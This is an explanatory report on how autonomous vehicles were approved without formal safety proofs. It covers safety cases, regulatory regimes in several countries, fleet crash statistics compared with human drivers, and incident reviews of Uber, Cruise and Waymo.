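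### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. The aircraft's recently completed safety case was meant to find hazards of this kind.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers", as *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case work as documentation. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, the review found that safety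 cases had created a "culture of paper safety".

The Ministry of Defence had also employed another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to do the job properly. Hiring a separate company therefore does not guarantee independent scrutiny, especially if everyone involved expects the system to be found safe.

### Claims that evidence can overturn

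Some claims in a safety case are so vague that no finding could refute them. For example, if a safety case claims that "the taxi responds appropriately to pedestrians", its author can argue after any incident that the response was appropriate in the circumstances. The top claim, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, is often just as vague. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". A crash count cannot refute a claim based on that definition until somebody sets a numerical limit for acceptable risk.

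One remedy, found in Koopman's work and in UL 4600, is the safety performance indicator, which attaches a measurement and a threshold to a particular claim. In the pedestrian example, the company could claim that its cars are late to locate fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, and keep measuring that rate after release. If the rate rises above the threshold, the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt, and the company has to fix the car or the argument. Average journey time also measures performance, but it is not a safety indicator because no safety claim depends on it.

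Indicators work best for frequent events. A large fleet could pass 30,000 pedestrians at crossings within days, whereas testing a claim about deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles. The company also has to act on the result. Waymo has engineers on call at all hours who can stop all or part of the fleet, but an outsider who doesn't know the thresholds cannot tell when they should have done so.

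Companies can also look for evidence against their own safety claims before release. Favarò and colleagues add two columns to Waymo's argument tables, one for limitations and one for counter-arguments. People who did not develop the evaluation methods write the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. This is a serious attempt to answer Leveson's criticism. But the counter-argument column records why the company rejected each alternative, and everyone who fills it in or reviews it works for Waymo. A reviewer chosen and paid by a regulator to find faults would be a stronger check.

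Supporters of safety cases accept part of Leveson's criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider confirmation bias a credible concern, though they reject some other objections as based on false premises, such as the idea that companies write a case only at the end of development. Hobbs reports research suggesting that a case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another discussion on the mailing list, had seen no systematic bias. He knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment to aviation authorities and to regulators that require safety cases.

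Rae took a position between them. He thought a good safety case should in principle be better than prescriptive rules, because someone still has to show that the rules suit the product. But he was not convinced that any industry, except possibly rail, consistently used safety cases properly. He compared safety cases to a car that is very safe below 40 mph but that everyone drives at 50, and said its maker must at some point stop calling it safe.

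### False assumptions in proofs and safety cases

A weak safety case can fail in the same way as a proof with false assumptions. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Its engineers had reused the navigation system from Ariane 4, arguing that it was proven in service. The record of successful flights was accurate, but Ariane 5 built up sideways speed faster than Ariane 4, and a number became too large for the software. Kane and colleagues note that Ariane 5 did not need the function involved, but the engineers had left it in to avoid having to qualify the system again.

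Rushby describes a similar failure in the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. A control function pushed the nose down based on readings from a single sensor, which was apparently faulty. As far as Rushby knew, the software had done what its requirements specified, so a proof that it met them would not have prevented the crashes.

A reader can find a mistake more easily in a formal proof than in a safety case. A proof checker confirms every step, which leaves only a list of assumptions to examine. Participants in the online discussion *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* proposed calling the result "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far engineers can shrink the list. In a safety case, the reasoning may also be faulty, and an important assumption may be left unstated. Rushby would reduce this problem by requiring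 the smaller claims to entail the larger one, so that the remaining doubt is about the evidence. However, a safety case can include evidence for the assumptions that a theorem takes as given.

In the pedestrian example, suppose worn brakes reduce the taxi's deceleration from 4 to 3 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance grows from 17.5 to 21.7 metres, so if it detects a pedestrian 20 metres away, it stops on the crossing. The theorem is still valid and the documents are in order. Only the fleet's braking measurements would reveal the problem, and only if someone at the company compares them with the deceleration assumed in the proof.

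## What regulators asked for

Countries differ on whether anyone outside the company must accept its safety evidence before the cars drive. Under type approval, a manufacturer submits documents and sample vehicles to an authority and may not sell the vehicle until the authority approves the type. Under self-certification, the American system, the manufacturer itself declares that its vehicle meets the rules.

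In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal standards. According to NHTSA, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency investigates if a certified vehicle appears not to comply. It can also order a recall. But Ann Carlson, its former acting head, told Insurance Journal (2025) that it cannot "require some sort of pre-approval" before a launch. There was therefore no federal approval step before deployment at which a proof could have been required.

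The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and mirrors, and how well a car protects its occupants. They do not test whether a vehicle can drive, because driving used to be done by people, whom the states license. A company that installs its software in an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals, as Waymo did, can meet every federal standard without showing that the software stops for pedestrians.

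### The approval that Washington considered in 2016

The Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, published by the Department of Transportation in September 2016, asked companies to explain in a letter how they had dealt with 15 safety topics. It also discussed powers that NHTSA lacked and might want. One was pre-market approval, modelled on the approval of aircraft, under which nobody could sell an automated vehicle until the agency had examined it. A milder version would have kept self-certification for the ordinary parts of the car and required approval only for the automated features. The department acknowledged that pre-market approval would need new legislation and many more staff.

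The idea went no further. In September 2017 a new administration replaced the policy with *A Vision for Safety*, which reduced the topics to 12 and invited companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments. That month the House of Representatives passed a bill that made safety assessments compulsory but barred the government from delaying deployment while it reviewed them. The Senate never passed its own version. The law firm Covington notes that NHTSA neither approves the self-assessments nor comments on them, and that companies have tended to submit general descriptions of their products.

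Aviation-style approval would have forced federal officials to decide what evidence was enough. It would not necessarily have required formal proof, since aviation authorities accept such proof but do not require it.

### California's permits

Unlike the federal government, California requires companies to get permits before they deploy autonomous vehicles. A company needs one permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to deploy. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the rules of 28 April 2026 require 50,000 miles in each testing phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. So a company must log at least 100,000 miles before deploying driverless robotaxis, and a million before deploying driverless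 heavy trucks. Twenty-five cars driving 200 miles a day would complete a 50,000-mile phase in ten days, so the requirement is a small obstacle to a serious company. Such a short distance is also weak evidence about serious crashes.

The safety case is the harder requirement. It must cover at least 14 topics, and the DMV evaluates it, with outside experts if necessary. Before granting a deployment permit, the department must give public notice and find that the company's testing shows no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. Covington notes that the rules do not define that phrase. They also require the DMV to approve a testing application that is "sufficient", but let the department decide what that means. This allows officials to accept new kinds of evidence but leaves applicants unsure what will pass.

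California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the state did not prescribe a method because there is "no single overarching safety standard" for automated driving. The department instead asks companies to say which standards and methods they applied. Its explanation of the safety case does not mention formal methods.

After comments from the industry, the department also asked only for a description of how the evidence supports the safety case, because the evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". An official can use the description to judge whether the argument makes sense, but would need the underlying material to check a proof or a simulation. The department abolished the disengagement reports that journalists had followed for years, saying they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report system failures that make a test driver take over.

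A permit also makes much of the operational design domain (ODD) legally binding. A company must apply for a modification to change any of seven things, from the level of automation to the operating days, and each application requires more mileage and paperwork. The DMV can revoke a permit, but it can also limit a fleet's size, area, speed or weather conditions. If the cars have a problem in fog, for example, the DMV can keep them off the road in fog without closing the whole service.

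### Approval in Europe, Britain and China

In Europe, automated driving came under the type approval system that already applied to cars. The closest thing to a formal specification was UN Regulation 157, which governments adopted in 2020 for lane keeping on motorways, at first only up to 60 km/h. Its requirement for responding to vehicles that cut in is an inequality, which the drafters could write because the regulation covered one driving task on roads without pedestrians. An engineer could in principle prove that a planner satisfies the inequality at every speed and gap, but approval authorities relied on audits and tests.

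EU Regulation 2022/1426 extended type approval to fully automated vehicles, initially with a limit of 1,500 cars of each type per year. It gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative target and lets manufacturers justify another measure. By the rule of three, confirming that target from driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. China is preparing a mandatory standard. Its delegate told a UN working party in January 2026 that the national rule built on the UN draft and added more detailed provisions, according to the session report in the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

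| Regime | What the company must show | Who checks | Can it stop deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | A declaration that the vehicle meets the equipment standards | The manufacturer, then NHTSA | Not in advance; NHTSA can investigate and order recalls |
| California, rules of April 2026 | 50,000 or 500,000 test miles per phase and a safety case | The DMV, with outside experts if needed | Yes; it can refuse, restrict or revoke permits |
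| UN Regulation 157 | Audited safety processes, track tests and a road test | A national approval authority and its test laboratory | Yes |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Safety management, a safety assessment, tests and reports from service | An approval authority in a member state | Yes |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | That the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | The transport secretary | Yes, once the full scheme starts, which the government planned for 2027 |
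| China, mandatory standard in preparation in January 2026 | Requirements based on the UN draft, with more detail | The industry ministry, which authorises vehicles for sale | Yes |
| UN rules of June 2026 | Safety management, a safety case, three kinds of test and monitoring | An approval authority, where type approval applies | Yes under type approval; elsewhere it depends on national law |

### The UN rules of June 2026

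On 24 June 2026 the UN forum adopted two parallel texts, because its members work under different treaties. One is a regulation for countries that recognise each other's type approvals. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries outside that arrangement, such as the United States and China, can adopt into their own law. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) summarises what it requires, and UN News reports similar requirements for the framework as a whole:

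- The manufacturer must run a safety management system, which auditors check, for the whole life of the driving system.
- It must write a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task.
- It must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulators are credible.
- After release, it must monitor how the vehicles perform and report the results, and every vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

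The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Formal proof does not appear in the list of tests.

Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the texts depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session report in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). One argument for this approach is that a company can tune a car to a published list of tests, the weakness Platzer's group saw in any fixed driving test. Another is that no list could cover the streets of every country that might accept the approval.

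Under this approach, the outcome depends on how well officials judge an argument. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) supplements the legal text with explanations and examples to help them. It covers safety cases, confirmatory tests and the credibility of simulators.

That judgement also matters abroad, because countries accept each other's approvals. In January the Swiss delegate asked whether the rules on the competence of approval authorities would apply to countries that only receive an approval. The British delegate replied that they would apply only to the authority that grants it. A country without specialists may therefore admit a car based on another country's assessment. It could recheck a machine-checked proof, except for the assumptions about the car, but it has no comparable way to recheck an expert opinion.

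The drafters did not have to settle every definition before the rules were adopted. In May, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". The draft already listed animal behaviours in an annex, but some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The working party postponed the question until July, and the forum adopted the rules in June without an answer. An engineer writing a formal specification would have had to settle the definition before proving anything about other road users.

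### Pedals, mirrors and a federal exemption

American officials helped write the UN rules but have not given up self-certification. Fischer (2026) reports in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that the national strategy of September 2026 seeks recognition for the American model in foreign markets. The strategy replaces the department's policy statements dating back to 2016 and creates no binding obligations.

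Two robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals have tested the federal system. Zoox, which Amazon owns, certified its own vehicle in 2022. In a letter to NHTSA, Zoox defended this as a reasonable reading of the standards but acknowledged that the agency considered some human controls compulsory. It later applied for an exemption.

NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption from parts of eight standards, including those for windscreen wipers, rear visibility and brakes, from 31 July 2026. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The legal basis is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies (NHTSA, 2026). The agency will also issue operational authorisations, which it can widen as the technology matures.

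For Zoox, the exemption requirement works much like a federal deployment gate, but it applied only because the company's vehicle lacked equipment for a human driver. Zoox would have needed no exemption if it had put the same software in a car that met all the equipment standards.

Tesla chose to certify the Cybercab itself. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs and told NHTSA that they met every applicable standard. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an investigation the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency is examining how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply.

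A week later the agency sent 21 requests for information that Tesla had to answer under oath. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reports that one concerns a rule requiring a foot control for the brakes. Others concern mirrors, turn signals and whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car. These questions are about the car's equipment, not how well it drives. Tesla replied but marked its whole answer confidential, so outsiders cannot judge its reasoning. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) points out that Tesla and the government both want to remove regulatory barriers and may disagree mainly about the pace.

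NHTSA is now working on the first federal standards for driving behavior. In an interview in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), its head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would identify "behavioral competencies" and devise tests for them, so that a manufacturer can know "with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. The agency hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. A $5 million research partnership with an affiliate of the engineering association SAE will gather data over three years.

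American law requires federal safety standards to be objective, which pushes the agency towards clear tests. The UN drafters moved away from such tests. A formal rule, such as a minimum following distance, would suit the American requirement better than a safety case does, because anyone with the right instruments can measure whether a car keeps its distance. But the agency could enforce such a rule with track tests, without a proof.

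### Safety cases that stay with the manufacturer

Two bills in Congress would bring safety cases into federal law. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would forbid a manufacturer to sell an automated vehicle without one. The manufacturer would need a safety case for each version of the driving system, and it would have to support the conclusion that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer would have to give it to the government only on request. States could no longer prohibit the sale of automated vehicles whose manufacturer had developed a safety case.

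Brooks (2026), who heads the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, told a House subcommittee that the safety case was a "quiz" that manufacturers would write and grade themselves and "never have to turn in." He was discussing a draft, but the bill introduced three weeks later still required companies to submit safety cases only on request. He is right about the lack of routine review, since no official would have to read the safety case before the cars go on sale. But the bill lists what a safety case must contain, and a manufacturer that sold cars without one would face civil penalties. These requirements are stronger than the voluntary self-assessments of 2017 but much weaker than Britain's offshore rules, which required the regulator to accept the safety case.

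The BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill, takes a similar approach to driverless lorries and other commercial vehicles. It would give the transport department two years to write a national standard, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). A manufacturer would then have to show in a safety case that its vehicle is at least as safe as one driven by a human. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* says the bill does not cover most robotaxis. Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress* reports a driver's objection that companies could in effect certify themselves. It also quotes a clause that would require manufacturers to update the safety case before any significant change to the system.

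A House committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026, but it had not become law by mid-November. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that campaigners wanted the Democrats to abandon the bill after the party won the midterm elections. Rick Larsen, the committee's likely new chair, said he would not start from scratch. By June, the two parties had not agreed on the SELF DRIVE Act in its own committee.

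*Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress in July to lift the caps on deployment and make safety management systems mandatory. Requiring these systems would bring American law closer to the UN rules, though auditing a company's processes is still not the same as approving its cars.

### Safe enough for whom

Regulators have mostly described the required level of safety in words that need interpreting, such as "unreasonable risk" or "careful and competent". *How can we know a self-driving car is safe?* (2021), by Jack Stilgoe, a social scientist at University College London, draws on 50 interviews with people who develop and study self-driving cars. Stilgoe found two main ways of thinking about safety. Some people look at performance figures, such as miles and crashes, while others ask why a system behaves as it does and how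 engineers should test it. People who want proofs belong to the second group.

Workshops with members of the public also raised concerns about the technology's purpose. Stilgoe concludes that asking "How safe is safe enough?" leads to asking what the cars need to be safe enough for, and for whom. A pedestrian bears some risk from a taxi service that she may never use, while its passengers and owners get most of the benefit. A proof might show how small that risk is under certain assumptions, but it cannot determine how much risk she should have to accept.

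*Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) describes how a bill to allow deployment in Washington, D.C., stalled in November 2026 as councillors and activists argued about lost jobs as well as public safety. Better evidence about braking would not have settled the argument about jobs. Councillors still need technical evidence, because they cannot decide whether a risk is acceptable without some idea of its size.

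### Why no regulator asked for a proof

The United States had no federal gate because manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but that does not explain why governments with a gate also did not require a proof. California, the EU, Britain and China all require permission before deployment or have passed laws to require it, and none of them is known to demand a proof of the whole vehicle.

Competition with China has clearly influenced recent American policy. When Duffy announced a federal framework in April 2025, he said the country was "in a race with China to out-innovate", according to Transportation Today's *NHTSA unveils automated vehicle framework*. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA) made the same argument when it urged Congress to adopt the rules for driverless lorries. This helps explain why officials have been removing obstacles, but statements from 2025 and 2026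 are poor evidence about why nobody required a proof in 2016, or in 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless service to the public.

Lobbying has left clearer traces, mostly in the details. Rep. Fong was behind several of the provisions on driverless lorries, and his office lists the trucking companies Aurora and Kodiak AI among their supporters. In California, comments from outside the DMV helped to end the disengagement reports and to limit what a safety case must include, but the DMV rejected companies' complaints that its safety case went further than UL 4600. The companies influenced how much they must disclose, but there is no sign that they defeated a proof requirement, because no regulator appears to have proposed one.

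The lack of a usable proof can explain the pattern across all these jurisdictions, which neither American law nor American lobbying can do. Nobody could write a specification for recognising pedestrians in camera images, so a regulator who demanded a proof of the whole car would have stopped every company. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because officials rarely say why they left out a requirement that hardly anyone has suggested.

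Regulators could have asked for a narrower proof, such as one that the planner always keeps a set distance, and accepted other evidence for perception. Mobileye had offered them a rule for that distance in 2017, and officials did write a safety limit as a formula in Regulation 157. A track test of that limit covers only a few speeds and gaps, but it includes the real car's sensors and brakes, which a proof about the planner leaves out.

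## What crashes and fleet data showed after deployment

Regulators let driverless cars onto the road without a formal proof of safety. The largest fleet, Waymo's, has since driven far enough for outsiders to compare its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026 it had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Waymo's online safety hub. Most of those miles were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles.

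### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The hub uses the method from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered the first 56.7 million driverless miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes in its review of such comparisons. The hub's newer figures follow the same pattern and count every crash of the stated severity in which something hit the Waymo, whoever was at fault.

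| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Injury, one vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Waymo calculates the middle column from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then adjusts every row except serious injury or death for unreported crashes. A federal study estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the recorded injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. It also gives more weight to the parts of a city where its taxis drive most, because dense districts have more crashes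 per mile.

The human figure must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of about 2.1 crashes per million miles. Comparing a taxi fleet's crashed cars with that number would make the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is.

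Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in the same postal areas. Waymo faced nine claims for property damage and two for injury, where human drivers would have faced 78 and 26. Part of that gap could reflect newer cars with better safety equipment, but Waymo (2024) still reports 86 per cent fewer property claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers of the latest vehicles. Liability claims mostly measure crashes for which the insured party is to blame, so they are weak evidence of whether a taxi's odd braking leads other people to run into it.

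### An outside count

Waymo employees wrote the 2025 comparison, and the company took part in the insurance study. The most thorough check by outsiders is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. It starts with the crash reports that NHTSA has required from every operator of automated cars since 2021. These include events that no ordinary driver would report, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on the car. The cost of the damage is also a poor measure of a crash's severity, because scraping an exposed sensor can be expensive.

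The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known brand. They reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, dropped those that were not crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, and judged 159 of the remaining 736 to be possibly reportable. Sixty-four of the 159 involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles by the end of 2024. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, a reduction of 68 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent).

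Their judgement of each case was subjective, but they counted doubtful ones against the automated cars. They judged that a Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in only ten of the 64 cases. Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos only 40 per cent less often, a difference that could be due to chance.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of 78 serious crash reports, describes a less familiar kind of crash. An SUV trying to drive around a Waymo on a freeway hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. This is fair because police data also leave out human-driven cars that nothing touched. But the statistics would therefore miss the kind of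 harm Mobileye's researchers feared, in which an automated car confuses other drivers and they crash into each other.

### How much the benchmark matters

Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers in both comparisons, but the two use very different figures for human drivers. The table gives the number of vehicles in injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Human drivers, Teoh and colleagues | Human drivers, Waymo | Waymo cars, Waymo's count |
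|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for almost all of the difference between its benchmark and that of Teoh and colleagues. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than five times as high as theirs, and geography is probably the main reason. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo used the county and gave extra weight to its busiest districts. Waymo's choice more closely matches the streets where its taxis drive, but it relies on more modelling.

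Waymo counts every alleged injury, including minor ones that Teoh and colleagues excluded. Even when that wider count is compared with their lower figures for human drivers, the combination least favourable to Waymo, its cars have between 47 and 63 per cent fewer injury crashes in each city. This is only a rough test because the two sets of figures cover different years, but it suggests that Waymo's cars do have fewer injury crashes, although the headline figure of 82 per cent is uncertain.

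Some differences remain after all the corrections. Nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for this because it has no hourly mileage for human drivers. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

Others object to using the average human driver as the benchmark. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls it far too low a bar, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a fleet "safe", since the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The average is still the right comparison for estimating what happens when driverless taxis replace ordinary driving, but it does not determine how well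 a company's cars ought to drive.

### The death rate is still unsettled

Waymo's vehicles had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, which is strong evidence of a lower crash rate. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for an observed count of three is about nine.

Waymo's 50 million miles are too few to show whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. In the data of Teoh and colleagues, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo would have had 1.1 fatal crashes, and it had none. But a fleet with the same rate as human drivers would also have had none about one time in three.

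At the same rate, there would be about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo's count of three serious crashes combines injuries and deaths. If two of the three were fatal, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

People have died in crashes involving Waymos, but the software did not necessarily drive badly. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

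In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman calculated that Waymo would need about 300 million miles without a death, which would take about 20 years at the 50,000 paid rides a week it was then giving. By the spring of 2026, the fleet was driving about 50 million miles a quarter, enough to cover that distance in 18 months. This growth has made collecting statistics on rare events much less hopeless than it looked in 2016, but only because Waymo was allowed to deploy before it had those statistics.

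### Other fleets

No comparable figures exist for Waymo's competitors. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, and Teoh and colleagues found that other companies publish little or no mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types across all reporting companies, which doesn't measure how often their cars crash. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) could compare Waymo with Cruise in San Francisco because California required both to report their mileage. Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile, though they had driven only about three quarters of a million driverless miles.

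Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, after the period Teoh and colleagues studied, and kept an employee in the car who could intervene. It marked the descriptions in its early crash reports as confidential, so nobody outside the company could apply the IIHS method to them. Tesla has published mileage for its driver-assistance system, but a human supervises that system and prevents some of its crashes. It is therefore unknown whether Tesla's software drives safely on its own. Apollo Go's much larger mileage is in China and elsewhere outside NHTSA's reporting system.

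### Uber in Tempe, 2018

One has to look at individual incidents to tell whether a proof would have prevented the remaining crashes, because crash rates do not show why those crashes happened.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver on board was travelling at about 44 mph in Tempe, Arizona, as Elaine Herzberg pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing the road away from a marked crossing.

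The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking to prevent hard braking for false alarms. The system also did not brake at full strength if braking could no longer prevent the crash. The safety driver had been watching a programme on her phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, as well as the state's weak oversight.

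The car had about 110 metres to stop and needed fewer than 50, even with the pause, so the main cause of the collision was the failure to track Herzberg and predict her path. A proof about the planner would have taken the predicted path as given. But the pause and the braking limit were explicit rules, and an engineer who tried to prove that the car brakes as hard as it can once it predicts a collision would have found both immediately. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have cut the impact speed to roughly 18 mph, so attempting the proof might have saved her life.

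### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the robotaxi pulled over, as it was programmed to do after such a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said Cruise had not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the victim, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision, and later paid a federal penalty for an incomplete crash report. The victim survived and received a settlement of roughly $10 million, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human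 Drivers?* (2026). General Motors ended the robotaxi business in December 2024.

A proof that the planner followed its rules would probably have succeeded, since pulling over was the intended response to the collision the system had inferred. Engineers would have needed a different rule, such as requiring a car that has hit anything to stay where it is until a person has checked underneath. The planner could follow that rule without information about which side was hit. However, cars would then block traffic after every scrape, which the designers had wanted to avoid.

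### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, a witness in Atlanta filmed a Waymo that stopped beside a school bus and then drove around its front while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Austin's school district, which has cameras on its buses, counted 19 illegal passes by Waymos as of late November and said that at least five had happened after Waymo told the district about software changes.

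Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December and said nobody had been hurt. The district kept recording violations, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. Writing about Waymo's broader record in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, Hawkins (2026) says a software fix has not always solved the problem.

This rule is about as easy to write down as any in traffic law. If the cars recognised the lights and arm but the planner still let them proceed, a model checker could well have found the sequence of events. The Atlanta case may have been an error of that kind, because the car stopped before it moved off. If the cars misread the lights, a proof would not have helped. The repeated violations suggest that Waymo had not fully understood the fault when it first tried to fix it.

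### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights over a large area. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended service that evening. The state utilities commission began looking into the incident.

Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and had driven through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. However, the cars sometimes send requests for remote staff to confirm what the cars have detected. They sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and the cars waited.

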